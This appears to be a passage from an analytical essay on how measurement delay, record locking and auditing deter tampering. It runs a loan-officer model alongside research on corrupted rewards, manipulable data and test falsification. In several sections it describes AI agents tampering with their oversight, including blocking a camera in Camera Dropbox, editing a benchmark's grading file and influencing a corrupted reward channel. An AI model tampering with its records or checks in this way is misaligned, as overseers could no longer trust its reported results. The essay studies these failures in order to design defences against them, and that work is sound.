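Audits help most when the wait is short, because the truth has had little time to surface. After ten years it has surfaced in 99% of cases anyway, and the remaining danger is that she will erase it. Extra audits of an unlocked record then add almost nothing, unless the auditors keep their own copy of what they find. Locking the record, by contrast, matters most when the wait is long.

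A handover shortens the officer's access to the file but not the bank's wait. If she hands the file to a colleague after three years and the bank still waits ten years to decide, the chance of catching her is at least (1 − e^(−10a)) × e^(−3b), or 74%. That is twice the figure for an officer who keeps the file throughout.

Keeping copies of the record is another protection, but the rule for reading them matters. Suppose the bank keeps three copies of the loan file, and the officer could gain control of each independently at rate b. The bank might believe the majority, or it might act if any copy contains the bad news.

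| Rule | 4-year wait | 10-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 58% | 37% |
| Majority of three copies | 64% | 30% |
| Any one of three copies | 83% | 74% |

After about seven years, she is more likely than not to control any given copy, so a majority vote starts to favor her. Acting whenever the copies disagree avoids this, but causes more false alarms if someone else could plant bad news about her.

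### Larger sums and more capable agents

The rate b can change, because deferring more pay increases the reward for controlling the record, and greater capability makes that control easier to get.

To see the effect of larger sums, let b rise by 0.1 for every $100,000 of deferred bonus, because the officer tries harder when more is at stake. With a four-year wait, her expected loss from skipping the checks is:

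| Deferred bonus | Expected loss, open record | Expected loss, locked record |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $58,000 | $76,000 |
| $250,000 | $80,000 | $158,000 |
| $500,000 | $59,000 | $245,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $16,000 | $333,000 |

A larger bonus always deters her more when the record is locked, but when it is open, a $1 million bonus deters her less than a $100,000 bonus does and no longer outweighs the $40,000 she saves. The proportional link between b and the bonus is an assumption. If effort added little control, the first column would keep rising for longer.

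Greater capability has a similar effect. If b rises to 0.5, the same value as a, the best wait with an open record falls to 1.4 years, and she is caught only 25% of the time. For a gain worth 40% of the bonus, no delay deters her with an open record once b passes about 0.23, while a locked record can still deter her until b reaches 0.75.

The best chance of catching her depends only on the ratio of b to a. If AI tools made agents twice as fast at gaining control and auditors twice as fast at finding the truth, the chance would still peak at 58%, but after 1.8 years instead of 3.6. More capable agents therefore make open records more dangerous only if they improve faster than auditors do. Everitt and colleagues expect tampering to become more common as agents improve, but they don't model auditors who improve too.

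For an AI system, b may depend more on the number of steps than on the number of years. Farquhar and colleagues give tampering with oversight tools as one reason longer tasks are harder to supervise. If the developers switch the system off before the wait begins, and no other copy has access to the record, b is zero throughout the wait. An otherwise open record is then effectively locked, so further delay can only help.

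### When the agent already has control

Some agents can alter the record from the first day. The chance of catching them with an open record is zero at every delay, so changing the delay doesn't help. The principal has to remove their access or find another source of information.

Myopic training is a different kind of shortening because it lowers the model's b and leaves T unchanged. It doesn't lower b to zero, since an agent may still come across an opportunity by accident. Myopic training gives no protection if tampering takes a single step.

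A short optimisation horizon also has a drawback that the formulas don't include. The developer can use a late reading only to check the overseer's approval, not to train the system. A short horizon is therefore most attractive when tampering takes several steps, the record is hard to lock and the overseer can judge each action in advance. If the record is already locked, the developer gives up good training information to prevent tampering that the lock largely prevents anyway.

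### How realistic the two rates are

Nobody seems to have measured b, for bankers or for AI agents. There is some evidence on a, and it doesn't fit a constant rate. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's analysis, the share of bad outcomes discovered rose from under half after three years to 70% after four, faster than its average rate over the first three years.

Slow discovery at the start makes a longer wait more valuable. With the Authority's figures and b still at 0.1, the chance of catching someone with an open record rises from at most 37% after three years to 47% after four. With a constant rate of 0.5, the same extra year adds less than one percentage point. A regulator choosing between three and four years should therefore pay more attention to how discoveries cluster than to the exact peak of a smooth curve.

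The two processes may also be connected. An officer who has skipped her checks has more reason to seek control of the file, and the first rumor of trouble may make her hurry. Both effects would make an open record worse than the table suggests, but an attempt to gain control may also expose her, which would make an open record better. The model also leaves out her impatience, which makes a distant bonus less effective even with a locked record.

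### A longer look at corrupt data

Research on corrupt rewards supports the distinction between more time and better access. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study a learner that sees a reward C(r) when the true reward is r, where the corruption C can vary by situation. They prove that if every kind of corruption is possible, any strategy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst strategy.

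The proof pairs each world with another in which the true rewards are reversed but the observed rewards are the same. Imagine a household robot that observes a reward of 1 when it stands in the shower and 0 when it bakes a cake. In one world these rewards are true. In the other, showering is worth 0 and baking 1, but a fault reverses both readings, so the robot observes the same numbers. At every step, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. This holds for any number of steps, and watching for longer brings the robot no closer to knowing which world it is in.

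The same problem appeared in their simulations, which put an agent on a grid with one corrupt square and up to four honest ones. The corrupt square showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, while each honest square was worth 0.9. After a million steps, an agent trained by Q-learning had an average observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of only 0.01 to 0.03. Another agent, which picked at random among the squares with high observed rewards, earned true rewards of 0.67 to 0.77 with four honest squares but at most 0.38 with one. This method therefore needs honest ways of scoring well to outnumber corrupt ones.

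The learner can avoid the problem if it can check each reward from somewhere else. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove that it can learn the true rewards in finite time if it can observe each one from at least one place known to be safe, such as the developers' laboratory. It can also learn them if it can observe each one from more than 2q places, of which at most q are corrupt, because the correct readings then outnumber the corrupt ones. A single trustworthy reading of each reward makes further observation worthwhile, and a locked record gives a principal such a reading.

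The proof assumes that the corruption stays the same over time. Everitt and colleagues list corruption that the agent can influence as an open question, and an open record allows this kind of corruption. In the example of the three loan files, the number of corrupt copies grows during the wait, so the majority rule satisfies their condition in the early years but may fail it later.

### Relying less on a record that agents can inflate

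A principal who can't lock the record can also reduce how much depends on it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model an agent whose observed result is

x = η + mβγ

Here η is the result the agent would produce without gaming, γ is her skill at gaming, and m is how easy the record is to manipulate. The principal gives the record a weight of β when estimating η, and a higher β makes the agent inflate her result more.

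In their numerical example, η and γ vary equally and independently from agent to agent, and m is 1. A principal who studied the data before anyone had a reason to game would set β at 1. One who kept updating the weight as agents responded would settle at 0.68. The best weight is lower still, at 0.59. The average squared error under each policy works out as follows:

| Weight on the record | Average squared error |
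|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (best) | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (keep updating) | 0.32 |
| 1 (trust it fully) | 1.00 |

Trusting the record fully is as bad as ignoring it. If the record becomes three times as easy to manipulate, the best weight on it drops to 0.33 and the smallest possible error rises to 0.56. As manipulation becomes easier without limit, the best weight approaches zero. Frankel and Kartik don't include time, but an open record probably becomes easier to manipulate over time. If so, a principal who reads it later should base less of the reward on it, which is the opposite of how deferred pay usually works.

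In this model the damage comes from differences in gaming skill. If everyone inflated the record by the same amount, the principal could subtract that amount and recover the truth. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) makes the related point that when stakes rise or manipulation gets easier, agents' behavior reveals more about their skill at gaming and less about what they would have done otherwise.

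The principal also has to keep her promise. Once agents expect a weight of 0.59, they game less, and the data then justify a weight of 0.74. But if a board raises the weight, agents will game more.

### Making falsification expensive

Another approach is to assume that people will cheat if they gain from it, and to design the test around the cost of cheating. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study an agent who wants approval and can secretly alter what goes into a test, as carmakers did when they fitted devices that lowered emissions during testing. The more the agent alters the result, the higher its cost.

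Suppose a candidate deserves approval with a true score of 60 or more, approval is worth 1 to every candidate, and each faked point reduces a candidate's payoff by 0.1. A pass mark of 60 would let in anyone with a true score of 50 or more. If the examiner raises it to 70, a candidate with 59 would lose 1.1 by faking enough points to pass, which is more than approval is worth, so they won't do it. A candidate with 65 would lose only 0.5, so they will fake the points and pass. All the deserving candidates are approved and nobody else is, even though many of the deserving candidates have cheated.

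This solution fails when faking costs less. At 0.05 a point, the pass mark would have to be 80, which is impossible if the scale stops at 75. The examiner can then do no better than set the mark at 75 and approve some undeserving candidates at random. A candidate with 59 would need to spend 0.8 to reach 75, so a 20% chance of approval without cheating is just enough to keep her honest. When faking costs still less, the examiner must also reject some candidates who deserve approval. If faking costs nothing, Perez-Richet and Skreta find that the test can be informative only if there is a way to detect falsification.

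The test happens once, so their model has no waiting time, but it suggests how waiting affects a record. While a record is open, the agent can look for easier ways to falsify it. As the agent finds them, the principal has to accept more errors. Locking the record keeps old entries hard to change. *Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024) distinguishes claims that an agent can misstate freely from evidence, such as a transcript, that takes effort or money to forge. An open record can start out as hard to forge as a transcript and become as easy to misstate as a claim by the time the agent is paid.

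### When a stricter check provokes manipulation

More auditing never hurts in the loan-officer model, because the officer's efforts to gain control don't depend on it. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) shows how it could do harm. In its model, an employer keeps a new worker on probation without knowing whether he is good or bad. A good worker always makes an effort, while a bad one can imitate him at a running cost. The employer chooses how often to look for proof of good work, which leads to hiring, and for proof of bad work, which leads to dismissal.

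The tests only reveal a bad worker who isn't imitating a good one, and a test that is too intense gives him reason to imitate. Let p be the yearly rate of passes for a worker who makes an effort and f the yearly rate of failures for one who doesn't. A bad worker will not imitate a good one as long as

p × (gain from being hired) + f × (loss from being fired) ≤ yearly cost of imitation

Suppose a bad worker would gain $100,000 by being hired and lose $20,000 by being fired, and imitating a good worker costs him $12,000 a year. The employer can then look for failures at a rate of up to 0.6 a year, or up to 0.12 if she looks only for passes. Cetemen and Dilmé find that the employer mostly uses one kind of test at a time. She looks for failures when the bad worker has little to lose, and for passes when he has little more to gain.

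Within these limits, probation is slow but accurate, and the employer ends up hiring only good workers and firing only bad ones. A longer probation helps her for two reasons. The worker doesn't get better at imitation, which is as hard each day in the fifth year as in the first. And she fires him as soon as she has proof of bad work, so he has no chance to alter it. Probation therefore works like a locked record, even though it allows manipulation. An employer who saved up the evidence for a review several years later would lose the second advantage.

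### The cases compared

The main cases differ in who could change the record and for how long. The loan officer case is a worked example, and the others come from experiments or investigations.

| Case | Who could alter the record | Did it stay open? | Steps needed to tamper | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae | Executives who oversaw the accounts and the internal auditors | Yes, for years | Several entries and estimates | Manipulation continued under three-year and five-year targets |
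| Camera Dropbox | The agent, by blocking the camera | Yes | Several moves | Agents tampered once the optimisation horizon was long enough |
| Loan officer, before a handover | The officer | Yes | One refinancing, repeated as needed | Hiding the problem costs her less than reporting it |
| Loan officer, after a handover | A colleague | Not to her | None available to her | Hiding the problem costs her more than reporting it |
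| Clawbacks | Executives who could resist a correction | Published figures stayed, but corrections needed approval | One refusal | Executives with more incentive pay were less willing to restate |
| Hindsight simulation | Nobody in the conversation | No | None available to the assistant | True utility rose from −0.71 to 0.18 |
| Benchmark hardening | The test agent, before hardening | Mostly not, after hardening | As little as one edit | Exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8% |

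The pattern fits the model but is weak evidence for it. The cases differ in many other ways, and none varied the measurement delay while holding access to the record fixed. Hindsight simulation changed both what the raters knew and when they judged, and some of the benchmark's protections did more than lock files.

Fannie Mae is closest to the case where the agent has control from the start, so extending a target from one year to five gave the company little extra protection. In the model, the regulator's examination is an increase in *a* that the executives couldn't offset. A longer bonus period would not have substituted for that examination.

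Clawbacks are harder to classify. An executive can't erase the published accounts or an auditor's objection, but she may be able to stop the objection from leading to a restatement. She is then like an agent with a locked record, who can still block new entries but can't delete old ones. On this reading, a longer clawback period shouldn't make the clawback less effective, but it won't catch the errors that executives keep out of the record.

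For AI systems, Camera Dropbox and the hardened benchmark point to different remedies. A shorter optimisation horizon worked in Camera Dropbox, where tampering took several moves. In the benchmark, an agent might need only one edit to a grading file, and restricting access to that file would protect it regardless of the training horizon.
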